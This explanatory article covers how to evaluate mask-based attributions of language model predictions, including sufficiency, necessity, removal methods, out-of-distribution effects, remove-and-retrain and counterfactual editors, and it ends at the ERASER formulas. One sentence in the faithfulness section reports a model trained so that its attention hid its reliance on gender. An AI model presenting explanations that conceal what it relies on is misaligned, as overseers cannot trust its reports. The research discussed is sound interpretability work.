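# How to evaluate mask-based explanations of language model predictions

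## What a mask explanation claims

A mask-based explanation marks the parts of a text that a language model's prediction depends on. It is a form of input attribution, the branch of interpretability research that traces a single model output to parts of the input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes input attribution from data attribution, which traces behaviour to training examples, and from component attribution, which traces an output to internal parts such as neurons.

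Before a language model processes text, a preprocessing program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token to a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible output. A classifier's possible outputs are a few labels, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. In a decoder-only model, the type behind today's chatbots, they are all the tokens in the vocabulary; the model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Neither kind of model returns reasons along with the probabilities, so people look for them by changing the input and observing the output.

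### The masked input

A mask gives each token a value λ between 0 and 1, the share of the token that stays in the input. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, write the masked input as

x̃ = λ·x + (1 − λ)·b

where x is the original sequence of embeddings and b is the replacement, an uninformative stand-in for whatever the mask hides. The sum runs token by token. Where λ is 1 the token stays as it was, and where λ is 0 the model receives only the replacement.

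A hard mask contains only 0s and 1s, so it amounts to a list of selected tokens. A soft mask also allows values in between, which are harder to interpret. At λ = 0.3, the model receives 0.3 times the token's embedding plus 0.7 times another vector, a blend that corresponds to no word. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, treat any value above zero as a leak of information, so the model may still need a token whose mask value is only 0.1. Their method therefore reports the probability that a token's mask value is not zero, instead of the value itself.

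A mask explanation also depends on whether it scores words or tokens. Brinner and Zarrieß use one mask value per word and apply it to all of that word's tokens, but others may score each token separately. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey with a reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that token scores and word scores are not directly comparable unless the grouping is stated.

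An invented example makes the rest easier to follow. A classifier with two labels receives the review "The plot was dull and boring". Only "dull" and "boring" affect its output. Six words allow 64 hard masks, and those 64 masks produce just three values:

| Words the mask keeps | Probability of "negative" | Number of hard masks |
|---|---|---|
| Both "dull" and "boring" (the full text included) | 0.95 | 16 |
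| Exactly one of the two | 0.90 | 32 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 16 |

The output when the mask keeps only the words in S is f(S), and N is the full set of words. Here f(N) = 0.95, f({dull}) = 0.90, and f(∅), with every word hidden, is 0.50, which is chance. "Dull" and "boring" are redundant because either word alone produces most of the rise from 0.50 to 0.95.

### Where masks come from

The direct method is to try subsets of the tokens and keep the smallest one that leaves the prediction roughly unchanged. A computer can try all 64 subsets of six words, but a text of 100 tokens has about 10^30 subsets, which is too many to try. De Cao and colleagues describe two common alternatives. Beam search extends only the few most promising subsets at each step. Leave-one-out scores each token by how much the output changes when only that token is removed, which can badly understate the token's contribution.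 In the running example, "dull" and "boring" score 0.05 each, although hiding both lowers the output by 0.45.

Another approach is to optimise the mask values. Brinner and Zarrieß do this separately for every input, using the gradient of a fixed, already trained classifier to find a mask that hides as much as possible while keeping the label's score high. An amortised explainer instead uses a second network, which trains on many inputs and then predicts masks for new ones. Barkan, Toib and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning*, found that about 1,000 training examples were enough. Their explainer, built on the small model RoBERTa, produces masks for Llama2 7B and Mistral 7B in a single pass, optionally followed by a few steps of tuning on the individual input.

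Amortisation saves time, but De Cao and colleagues also argue for it because an optimiser working on one input at a time can exploit quirks of that input. On a question-answering example, their method without amortisation gave pathological masks like those from exact search. The amortised version must choose the mask from the model's hidden states, using a rule that holds across the dataset.

The last way to get a mask is to take any attribution method that ranks tokens and choose a cut-off, which gives a hard mask. *DMDIntel* (2026) compares methods by replacing each one's top k tokens with whitespace characters and recording the drop in accuracy and confidence. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also masks the top-ranked tokens, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Learned soft masks are often converted to hard masks with a cut-off too. For example, *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency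 and Necessity* (2026), which deals with tabular data, rounds its mask at 0.5.

With a borrowed mask, the evaluator's choices determine part of the explanation. In the leave-one-out scores above, the two adjectives tie, so k = 1 requires an arbitrary choice between them, while k = 3 forces the mask to include a word that has no effect. Rounding a soft mask can also change the explanation. A soft mask with 0.4 on each adjective might preserve the prediction quite well, but rounding at a threshold of 0.5 removes both adjectives, so anyone who rounds a mask has to test the rounded version.

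### Enough, needed, or everything the model used

"These words explain the prediction" has at least three readings, and they come apart even in a six-word review.

A mask explanation can claim that the selected words are sufficient for the prediction, or that they are necessary for it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set S ε-sufficient when f(S) is within a tolerance ε of f(N), where f(S) is averaged over draws of the hidden features from a reference distribution. It calls S ε-necessary when hiding only S brings the output within ε of f(∅), the output when every feature is hidden.

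Set ε to 0.1 in the running example. Then {dull} is sufficient, since 0.90 is close to 0.95. It is nowhere near necessary: without "dull" the output is still 0.90, a long way from 0.50. The same goes for {boring}. The pair {dull, boring} is both sufficient and necessary. (In everyday speech "needed" is often weaker and means only that removal changes something. By that standard each adjective is needed, to the tune of 0.05.)

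The reverse case also occurs. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, construct a rule-based model that scores what a beer review says about taste. It gives "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6, which requires "Tastes" and either one of the adjectives. "Tastes" is therefore necessary but contributes nothing on its own.

Both definitions have a trivial solution, the whole input. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) notes that larger subsets are in general more likely to be sufficient, so most studies look for the smallest. Under a size limit, sufficiency and necessity can favour different words, but not entirely different sets. Suppose S is sufficient and stays sufficient whatever words we add to it, and T is necessary. If S and T shared no word, hiding T would leave all of S in place,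 so the output would lie within ε of f(N). Because T is necessary, the output would also lie within ε of f(∅). Then f(N) and f(∅) would be at most 2ε apart. This is impossible if ε is less than half the distance between them, so in that case S and T must share at least one word.

The third reading, that the highlighted words are the ones the model used, is what most people have in mind when they look at a highlighted text, and it is the hardest to justify. De Cao and colleagues trained a small network to decide which of two digits occurs more often in a sequence, for instance whether there are more 8s than 1s. It was right on over 99% of test cases. Exact search explains a "yes" with a single 8, because the network gives the same answer when it sees only that 8. But the network could not have scored so well without counting both the 8s and the 1s. Searching for necessary tokens also leaves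 out the 1s, because hiding the 8s is enough to overturn the answer. De Cao and colleagues use the term hindsight bias for the mistake of concluding that the model worked without a token because the token can be dropped once the outcome is known.

The readings can differ even when we know the model completely. Camburu and colleagues show this with another model, which has only four lines of code. It returns 0.9 if the text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice", otherwise 0.6 for "good", otherwise 0. On "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7. The smallest sufficient subset is {nice}. The Shapley value, which averages what a word adds over every order in which the words could be put back, gives "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3. Both answers are true, but each leaves something out. The smallest sufficient subset doesn't show that the model would have returned 0.6 because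 of "good" if "nice" were absent, and the Shapley values don't show whether the model needed both words or either one. The two methods answer different questions, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

### Fixing the target output

So far f has been the probability of a label, but a different choice of f can change how the same mask is judged. In the running example, cutting the text to "dull" loses 0.05 of the 0.45 that separates the full text from the empty one, or one ninth. If f is instead the log-odds of "negative" against "positive", log(p/(1 − p)), the full text gives 2.94, "dull" gives 2.20 and the empty text gives 0, so the same mask loses about a quarter.

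The choice can also change which tokens get selected. A classifier computes a raw score for each label, called the logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. A word that raises every label's logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. According to Brinner and Zarrieß, their optimiser therefore highlights only evidence specific to a class when it maximises that class's log-probability. If it maximises a function of the class's logit alone, it also highlights evidence that the class shares with other classes.

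Decoder-only models require more decisions. To get a label probability from Llama2 and Mistral, Barkan and colleagues prompt the model to answer with a class token such as "pos" or "neg", then normalise the logits at the first generated position over those tokens alone. The result measures the model's preference between the two tokens but doesn't show whether the model was likely to generate either. Barkan and colleagues also mask only the text being classified, never the instructions and examples in the prompt, so the explanation cannot attribute the prediction to those parts. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* uses the correct answer's token as its target, which matches the model's prediction only when the model is right.

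When the output is a sentence, the usual target is its log-probability. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) feeds the model the original output y token by token and sums log P(y_j | y_<j, x′), the log-probability of each token given the earlier ones and the reduced input x′. This requires access to the model's probabilities. In the same paper's alternative, the model writes a new text from the reduced input, and a separate model judges whether that text entails the original sentence. The two targets can disagree when the model says the same thing in other words under a mask, because the log-probability target penalises paraphrases. A single mask for a long output also obscures differences within it. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that attribution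 methods can distribute their scores very differently from one generation step to the next.

People who ask for an explanation often want to know why the model gave one answer rather than another. The natural target is then the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, which equals the difference between their logits, so evidence that favours both answers equally cancels. For the prompt "The capital of France is", we would expect "capital" to matter for "Paris" against "Lyon" and "France" to matter for "Paris" against "Rome", so the two masks could differ without either being wrong. This is why it helps to state the model and the exact scalar being explained, which is the first item on Sarpong and Commey's checklist. They call attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because the same prompt can yield different outputs from one sample to the next.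 An evaluator should therefore at least fix the output text before explaining it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, give an extreme example of each. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If researchers instead asked people which words they would rely on and presented the answer as the model's explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

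Asking people which masks look right does not test whether the masks are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human annotations of the important words fail for a related reason, because they record which words a model should use. Suppose the classifier in the running example had picked up a quirk of its training data and called every review with the word "plot" negative. Annotators would still mark "dull" and "boring", so the faithful mask, {plot}, would score zero against their annotations, even though it is the one mask that would have exposed the fault. Lyu and colleagues note that when an explanation looks odd, either the model reasons oddly or the explanation is unfaithful, and human judgement cannot tell which.

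Measuring whether explanations help people at a task does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlights on content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the words were chosen at random. Explanations can also mislead people. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pruthi and co-workers trained a model to place almost no attention on "he" and "she" while still relying on gender, so its attention weights made it look unbiased.

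None of this gives a pass-or-fail test for faithfulness. Lyu and colleagues find no agreed formal definition. Jacovi and Goldberg think we will probably never find a strictly faithful explanation, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. They call instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness for a given model, task or region of inputs.

### The criteria in brief

The sufficiency gap and comprehensiveness both measure degrees of faithfulness. The sufficiency gap is how far the target output falls when only the selected tokens are kept, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls when only those tokens are removed. Conciseness is how few tokens the mask selects. Contiguity is how far the selected tokens form unbroken phrases, which Brinner and Zarrieß want because "good" means something else after "not". A mask should also treat correlated tokens, which tend to occur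 together in the data, and redundant ones, like "dull" and "boring", in a way that matches how the model uses them. Finally, it should be free of encoding, in which the choice of positions reveals the label. For example, if an explainer kept "The" in every negative review and "was" in every positive one, a second network could recover the label perfectly from words that carry no sentiment.

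## Choosing how to remove tokens from the input

Computing comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap requires the model's output for a text with some of its words hidden. Language models have no standard way to process a missing word, so the evaluator must either put something in its place or change how the model processes the text. The running example assumes f({dull}) = 0.90, but with a real classifier this number would depend on how the evaluator hid the other five words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing faithfulness scores only under identical perturbations, because the results depend on the removal method.

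### What the model receives

Suppose an evaluator wants the comprehensiveness of the mask {dull, boring} and has to hide both adjectives in "The plot was dull and boring". If each word is one token, the options look like this, with ■ for a special token:

| Removal method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | "The plot was and", with "and" moved from fifth place to fourth |
| Mask token | "The plot was ■ and ■", where ■ marks a hidden word |
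| Padding token | "The plot was ■ and ■", where ■ is normally filler after a text |
| Zero or learned embedding | Six positions, two of which hold a vector that matches no word |
| Blocked attention | The full sentence, but no position can read from "dull" or "boring" |
| Fluent substitutes | A normal sentence, such as "The plot was long and winding" |

Deletion takes the least computation and works on any model, including one available only through a company's API. But it can leave a broken sentence. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids deletion because it changes the position of every later token and requires tokenising the remaining text again, which may split it differently.

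Replacing a token with a mask token keeps the other tokens in their positions. Encoder models such as BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained to predict the word behind a mask token, so they process it as a hidden word rather than as the absence of a word. In "The plot was dull and ■", the model may infer that the hidden word is another complaint. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) points out that pretraining masked only 12% or 15% of the tokens. An evaluation may mask all of them. Later training on unmasked text can also undo what the model learned about the mask token. Decoder-only models usually have no mask token, so the evaluator has to add one or write a placeholder into the text.

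Padding tokens normally lengthen short texts so that a model can process them alongside longer ones, and the model ignores them. Putting padding in the middle of a sentence and letting the model read it departs from this use. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that take images and text, replaces question tokens with padding in this way. It hides tokens in at most 20 groups to save computation, so each evaluation needs at most 21 runs of the model.

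*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tested whether its results held when it used padding instead of zero embeddings. One of its own methods had the best or tied-best average in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the ranking against other methods stayed the same on LLaMA and Qwen. The paper avoids using beginning-of-text and end-of-text tokens as filler because they can become attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of the text's content. But Qwen uses the same token for padding and the end of a text, so its padding may have the same problem.

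Replacing a token's embedding with zeros requires access to the model's input vectors. The model may not treat a zero vector as a missing token, since no word has that embedding. A learned vector can work better if the model trains with it. If an explainer instead fits the vector to preserve predictions, the vector may favour a label. A vector that favours the negative label would make every negative review seem explainable by very few words.

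Hiding a word also changes how the model processes the others. Attention is the mechanism by which each position in the model takes in information from other positions, and the model recomputes it for every input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* therefore proposes two versions of the test. In one, the model recomputes its attention after the removal, so the output reflects both the missing word and the model's adjustment to its absence. In the other, the evaluator holds attention at its values for the full text, so the change in output comes mainly from the content of the hidden words. The fixed version comes closer to measuring what a word contributed in the original run, but it puts the model in a state that it wouldn't reach by itself.

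Blocked attention leaves the text and positions intact and stops every position from attending to the hidden token. It requires access to the model's internals. In a decoder-only model, the block must apply from the start, while the model processes the prompt. If it begins only when the model generates the answer, the representation of "and" may already contain information from "dull", and later positions can attend to it.

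Replacing tokens with fluent substitutes avoids leaving gaps. ReAGent, a method for decoder-only models, uses RoBERTa to suggest replacements and measures how the output changes. But a substitute adds evidence of its own, so replacing the adjectives with "long and winding" tests something different from replacing them with "clever and moving". Averaging over many substitutes reduces the dependence on any one, but requires a second model and many more runs.

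In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five of these options on BERT and RoBERTa. They hid a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell on two tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy fell by up to 10.45 points more with zero embeddings than with mask tokens, and RoBERTa's fell by up to 4.72 points more with deletion than with blocked attention.

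Averaging over BERT's suggested substitutes regularly gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method's, even though it was the only option designed to produce normal text. Hase and colleagues treat accuracy as a proxy for how familiar the altered input is to the model. But if a substitute changes "dull" to "clever", a model that classifies the new sentence correctly will be marked wrong against the old label. Low accuracy may therefore reflect substitutes that change the sentence's meaning as well as unfamiliar text.

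### Lost evidence or strange text

Suppose that replacing both adjectives with mask tokens lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.50. The loss of the adjectives could have caused this drop of 0.45, but so could the mask tokens, because text with such gaps may never have occurred in training. The out-of-distribution objection is that we therefore can't assume the whole drop is due to the missing adjectives.

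As a control, the evaluator could instead hide "The" and "was", which don't affect this classifier's prediction when the text is intact. If the probability still fell to 0.75, the gaps alone would have lowered it by 0.20. The original drop of 0.45 could then no longer be treated as the effect of the adjectives alone. Subtracting 0.20 from it would be too simple a correction, because gaps in different places can have different effects.

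Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, 2018) showed how large the effect can be in images. Their classifier was right on 76.68% of clean test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

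The distortion can also favour a particular answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts of the image, with the tumour still visible. They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs:

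bias = Σ_c q(c) · log(q(c)/p(c))

Here q(c) is the share of masked inputs that the model assigns to class c, and p(c) is the share of clean ones. If a sentiment classifier labels 50% of clean reviews negative and 80% of masked ones, the bias is 0.8·log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. Because the gaps themselves push this model's output towards "negative", decisive words would look unimportant in negative reviews and too important in positive ones. The bias can be zero even when masking causes errors, because the class shares stay the same if masking flips as many reviews from positive to negative as from negative to positive.

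Hase and colleagues think the usual form of the objection is too weak. They argue that, for one fixed model, the output unambiguously fell because the evaluator replaced some words. Asking what the model would have done if such texts had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained differently.

Their own argument starts from the premise that people expect an explanation to show how the model learned to interpret words as evidence. But on unfamiliar inputs, the model's output depends heavily on things the data never settled, such as its random initial weights. They imagine a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction by masking, the evaluator compares it with the output for a lone mask token. The training data contained no mask tokens, so every explanation depends on an output the model had no chance to learn. The comparison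 accurately describes the model's behavior, but readers will take it as a description of what the model learned.

This version of the objection is harder to avoid. It applies when an evaluator measures how a model responds to texts with gaps and presents the result as the reason for a prediction on a normal text. An evaluator who only wants to know how a deployed model responds to texts with gaps can measure that directly and ignore the objection.

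### Training the model on masked text

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train on masked inputs too. They add a second copy of every example to each training batch, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. The resulting models lost 0.7 points of accuracy on intact texts, averaged over six datasets, and became up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked ones. After this training, the choice of removal method hardly mattered, and the clearest remaining difference was 2.23 points between blocked attention and zero embeddings with 80% of the tokens hidden.

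Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores often got worse, even when the same search procedure chose the words. Hase and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust the better scores, because it is easier to find a set of words that pushes a model's confidence to an extreme when the model wasn't trained on inputs with missing words.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar extend the idea to every level of masking. Their masked fine-tuning leaves half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. They call the result a faithfulness measurable model, because an evaluator can mask its inputs without retraining it. This makes the masking test easier to interpret, but it does not make the model's explanations faithful.

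They applied the method to RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets, with five training runs each, and found no loss of performance on intact text, though training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. They also tested the models with every token hidden. The input then contains no information except the text's length, so a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while those with masked fine-tuning effectively matched it.

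Partly masked texts have no such reference point, so they are checked with a statistical test called MaSF. MaSF first records how the model's internal values are distributed on a randomly masked validation set. It then calculates how unusual these values are for each test text masked according to an explanation, and combines the results into one p-value for the whole dataset. A low p-value means that at least some of the texts appear to be out of distribution for the model. The test uses the explanation's own masks because hiding the most important words produces different patterns from hiding words at random.

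Only masked fine-tuning passed consistently, although the test flagged a few datasets when every token was hidden. Madsen and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the scarcity of fully masked texts in the validation set. Passing does not prove that the inputs are familiar to the model, because the test assumes they are and a pass means only that it failed to refute that assumption. The test also examines the model's internal values without checking whether its predictions make sense.

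They repeatedly masked the words that an attribution method ranked highest, recalculated the ranking each time, and compared the fall in performance with that from random masking. A method scores 0% if it does no better than random masking and 100% if it immediately brings performance down to its fully masked level. On SST-2, a simple gradient method scored 40.4%. Leave-one-out scored 171.3% when it distinguished words that supported the prediction from words that opposed it, and a beam search that directly optimised the masking order scored 187.3%. Scores can exceed 100% because removing only the words that support a label can make the model predict the opposite label.

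Those figures do not prove that masked fine-tuning made the explanations more faithful, because Madsen and colleagues did not run the same measurement on ordinary models, where they consider it invalid. The test also scores words by masking them, which explains the high scores of leave-one-out and beam search, since both choose words the same way.

The larger, practical limit is that masked training only supports conclusions about the model that received it. This is enough for a company that plans to deploy that model, but not for an auditor who has to explain an existing classifier. Decoder-only models are harder still because they lack a mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest introducing one during training, or telling an instruction-tuned model in the prompt that some content is redacted, but leave both to future work.

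Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation and doesn't change the model. They replace the model's raw label scores z with Wz + b, fitting W and b so that the corrected output on a masked input matches the original prediction on the unmasked input. With m labels, this requires only m² + m parameters. Because the distortion grows with the share of hidden features, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each masking rate. They tested the method partly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answering medical questions, with a placeholder string replacing each hidden word, and found that it reduced the bias towards particular answers.

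The correction can undo a general bias towards one label, but it can't recover distinctions that the gaps have already erased from the model's scores. As with retraining, the evaluator is explaining a modified system, though the correction changes it much less.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues' solution, remove-and-retrain, was to train new models on the damaged inputs. They used an attribution method to rank the features of every training and test example, replaced the top-ranked share with a constant, trained new models from scratch, and measured their accuracy. If accuracy fell further than after random removal, the top-ranked features were informative. They trained five models for each setting to average out chance differences between runs.

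They checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. A deliberately wrong ranking put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones remained to be removed.

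Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the procedure to text by removing words in stages and retraining the model after each stage. They tested RoBERTa and an older type of network on eight datasets and found that an attribution method's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so a good result in one setting does not carry over to another.

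Retraining removes the strangeness of the altered inputs, but it produces a different model from the one that the attribution method explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed features were informative to the original model. The classifier with a quirk from the previous section shows where this argument falls short. It labels every review with the word "plot" negative, so {plot} is the faithful mask. If "plot" is removed from all the reviews, a retrained classifier can learn from "dull" and "boring" instead, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful mask gets a poor score.

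*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) uses two coin tosses to prove that an attribution containing no information about the model can score better than one that shows what the model relies on. The label is the result of the first coin. An attribution that shows which coin a model relies on will sometimes point to the second. Removing the second coin leaves the first, so a retrained model can still predict the label. An attribution that always points to the first coin, whatever the model does, scores better because removing that coin also removes the information needed to predict the label.

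They found the same weakness in practice. In a version of the paper for a 2026 workshop, they blurred attribution maps for images. Blurring doesn't use the model, so it can't add information about it, yet it improved the remove-and-retrain score in 76 of 81 comparisons. This is probably because blurring causes pixels to be removed in whole patches. On a dataset of bird photographs, accuracy after retraining was 71% when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when one random block of the same size was removed. Text has no exact equivalent of a blur, but removing a whole phrase may similarly destroy more information than removing scattered words.

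Remove-and-retrain therefore measures which features are useful for predicting the label from the data. This is worth knowing about a dataset, but it is weak evidence about a particular model. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, and the new model can learn to predict the label from the pattern of removed words.

### Letting another model rewrite the text

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) presents an alternative for decoder-only models that leaves the explained model unchanged. A second model, the editor, fills the gaps left by the removed tokens with fluent text meant to change the prediction.

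An editor model learns to restore texts in which 5% to 50% of the tokens are hidden, given the correct label. At test time, an attribution method ranks the tokens of a new text. The top 10% are hidden, and the editor fills the gaps, given the label that the explained model ranked second. For "The plot was dull and boring", it might write "The plot was brilliant and moving". If the explained model's prediction does not change, another 10% are hidden, and so on up to 50%. The attribution method that needs the fewest changes to alter the prediction counts as the most faithful.

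They also measured how unfamiliar the usual replacements are. They counted a text as out-of-distribution if the explained model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned to classify film reviews and one instruction-tuned for general use. The ranges below cover three attribution methods on SST-2.

| Replacement | Out-of-distribution, fine-tuned model | Out-of-distribution, instruction-tuned model |
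|---|---|---|
| Three editors | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| Deletion | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Unknown-word token | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Mask token | 0.0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Blocked attention | 0.0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |

Replacing words with a mask token is a common practice. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) does this with large language models and states that it introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. That may be true of some models, but given the results in the instruction-tuned column, it needs checking for each one.

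The low figures for the fine-tuned model are less trustworthy. By construction, about 1% of the original sentences count as out-of-distribution, so a rate of 0.0% for masked sentences would mean that they are more typical than the originals. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh attribute the low figures to fine-tuning, which they say makes models less sensitive to changes of style. It may also be that the probabilities the fine-tuned model assigns to text are no longer a good way to detect out-of-distribution sentences. Either way, the figures do not show that the model's predictions on masked sentences are meaningful.

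The choice of replacement also affected how attribution methods ranked for the instruction-tuned model, where only the three editors gave closely matching rankings. For the fine-tuned model, all the replacements ranked the methods similarly. On SST-2, with the smallest editor, the best gradient method changed the fine-tuned model's prediction after hiding 33.4% of the tokens on average, compared with 44.6% when tokens were ranked randomly. For the instruction-tuned model, the averages were 40.8% for the best method and 44.8% for random ranking. On a news dataset, no method consistently beat random ranking for that model. The averages count texts whose prediction never changed as 50%, which makes the differences smaller.

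Fluency has a drawback here too, because the editor adds evidence for another label as well as removing evidence. If it turns "dull" into "brilliant" and the prediction changes, the new word may have caused the change, whether or not the model had relied on "dull". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor might exploit the explained model's shortcuts. Agreement among editors does not rule this out, since all three learned the same task in the same way. The method is better suited to finding which words an opponent would have to change than to finding which words the model used.

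### A definition that requires familiar interventions

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) includes the model's familiarity with altered inputs in its definition of faithfulness. It defines an attribution as faithful for a stated family of interventions, such as replacing single tokens with the mask token, if two conditions hold. The first, agreement, requires the attribution's scores to predict the effects of those interventions within a set tolerance. The second, validity, requires the model to have been trained on the altered inputs or explicitly prepared for them.

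Naming the family of interventions makes an explanation more precise. The leave-one-out scores of 0.05 each for "dull" and "boring" are exact for hiding either word alone, but their sum of 0.10 is far below the true drop of 0.45 from hiding both.

The paper introduces Steerling-8B, a language model that meets the validity condition for masking by design. It learned to write by restoring text in which mask tokens had replaced a random share of the tokens, from none to all, so a mask token has a trained meaning however many tokens are masked. In an ordinary model, zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary placeholders have no trained meaning. According to the paper, the output after such a replacement therefore reflects how the model extrapolates rather than the effect of the hidden word.

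Most models in use were not trained this way, and the definition offers little guidance for them. Read strictly, it rules out every masking explanation of such a model, however well the scores predict what happens. According to the paper, explanations added after training can succeed in principle and only lack a guarantee, but the definition has no category for those that do succeed. It also doesn't allow for degrees, although an evaluator needs to treat some deletions differently from others. Deleting "dull and" leaves "The plot was boring", an ordinary sentence that a standard model can handle, while deleting both adjectives leaves a fragment.

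For an ordinary model, it makes sense to measure how much the removal method affects the result. The evaluator can hide random words at the same rate as a control, repeat the test with two or three removal methods, and check whether the conclusion holds. If {dull, boring} beats random pairs under deletion, mask tokens and fluent substitutes, the unnatural input produced by any one method is unlikely to be the whole reason. If the ranking changes with the method, the result depends on the method as well as the model.

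### Answers from memory and refusals

A large language model may disregard the text, even when the input is familiar, and answer from what it learned in training. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on explanations that models write about themselves, describes this problem. It cites studies in which models still predicted a sentiment after every sentiment word was removed, and others in which models answered questions that lacked the necessary information.

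Suppose a prompt contains a passage stating that Paris is the capital of France and then asks for the capital. If the passage is hidden, the model will still output "Paris". The model may have answered from memory both times, or it may have used the passage when it was there and memory only when it was not. Removing the passage gives the same result in both cases, although Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest reading such a result as evidence against an explanation that credits the passage.

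Substituting a token, rather than removing it, can better distinguish a model that uses the passage from one that answers from memory. If the passage is changed to say that the capital is Lyon and the model answers "Lyon", it evidently can follow the passage. This doesn't prove that it followed the original text, but it shows that an unchanged answer after removal didn't prove that it ignored the text. Whichever method they use, evaluators should report f(∅), the output with all the evidence hidden. When f(∅) is already close to f(N), the output with all the evidence present, there is almost no drop for any mask to explain.

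Odd inputs can also change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the hidden words. Herrewijnen and colleagues mention refusals and note that even a missing comma can alter a prediction. A model that receives "The plot was and" may respond with a request for the rest of the sentence. The probability of "negative" then drops sharply, although the drop doesn't reflect a change in how the model classifies the review.

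Normalising the target output over "pos" and "neg" alone hides this, because a model that was about to refuse still appears to choose between them. Recording the total probability of the two tokens before normalising reveals the problem. For example, the total might fall from 0.98 on the full text to 0.03 on the masked text.

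## Measuring whether a mask is faithful to the model

Once the target output and the removal method are fixed, scoring a mask takes two more runs of the model, one on only the selected tokens and one on everything except them. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer, introduced the two measures that compare these runs with the run on the full text. DeYoung and colleagues offered the measures as a starting point and called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question, but both remain in wide use.

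### Sufficiency gap and comprehensiveness

If R is the set of selected tokens, then

sufficiency gap = f(N) − f(R)

comprehensiveness = f(N) − f(N without R)

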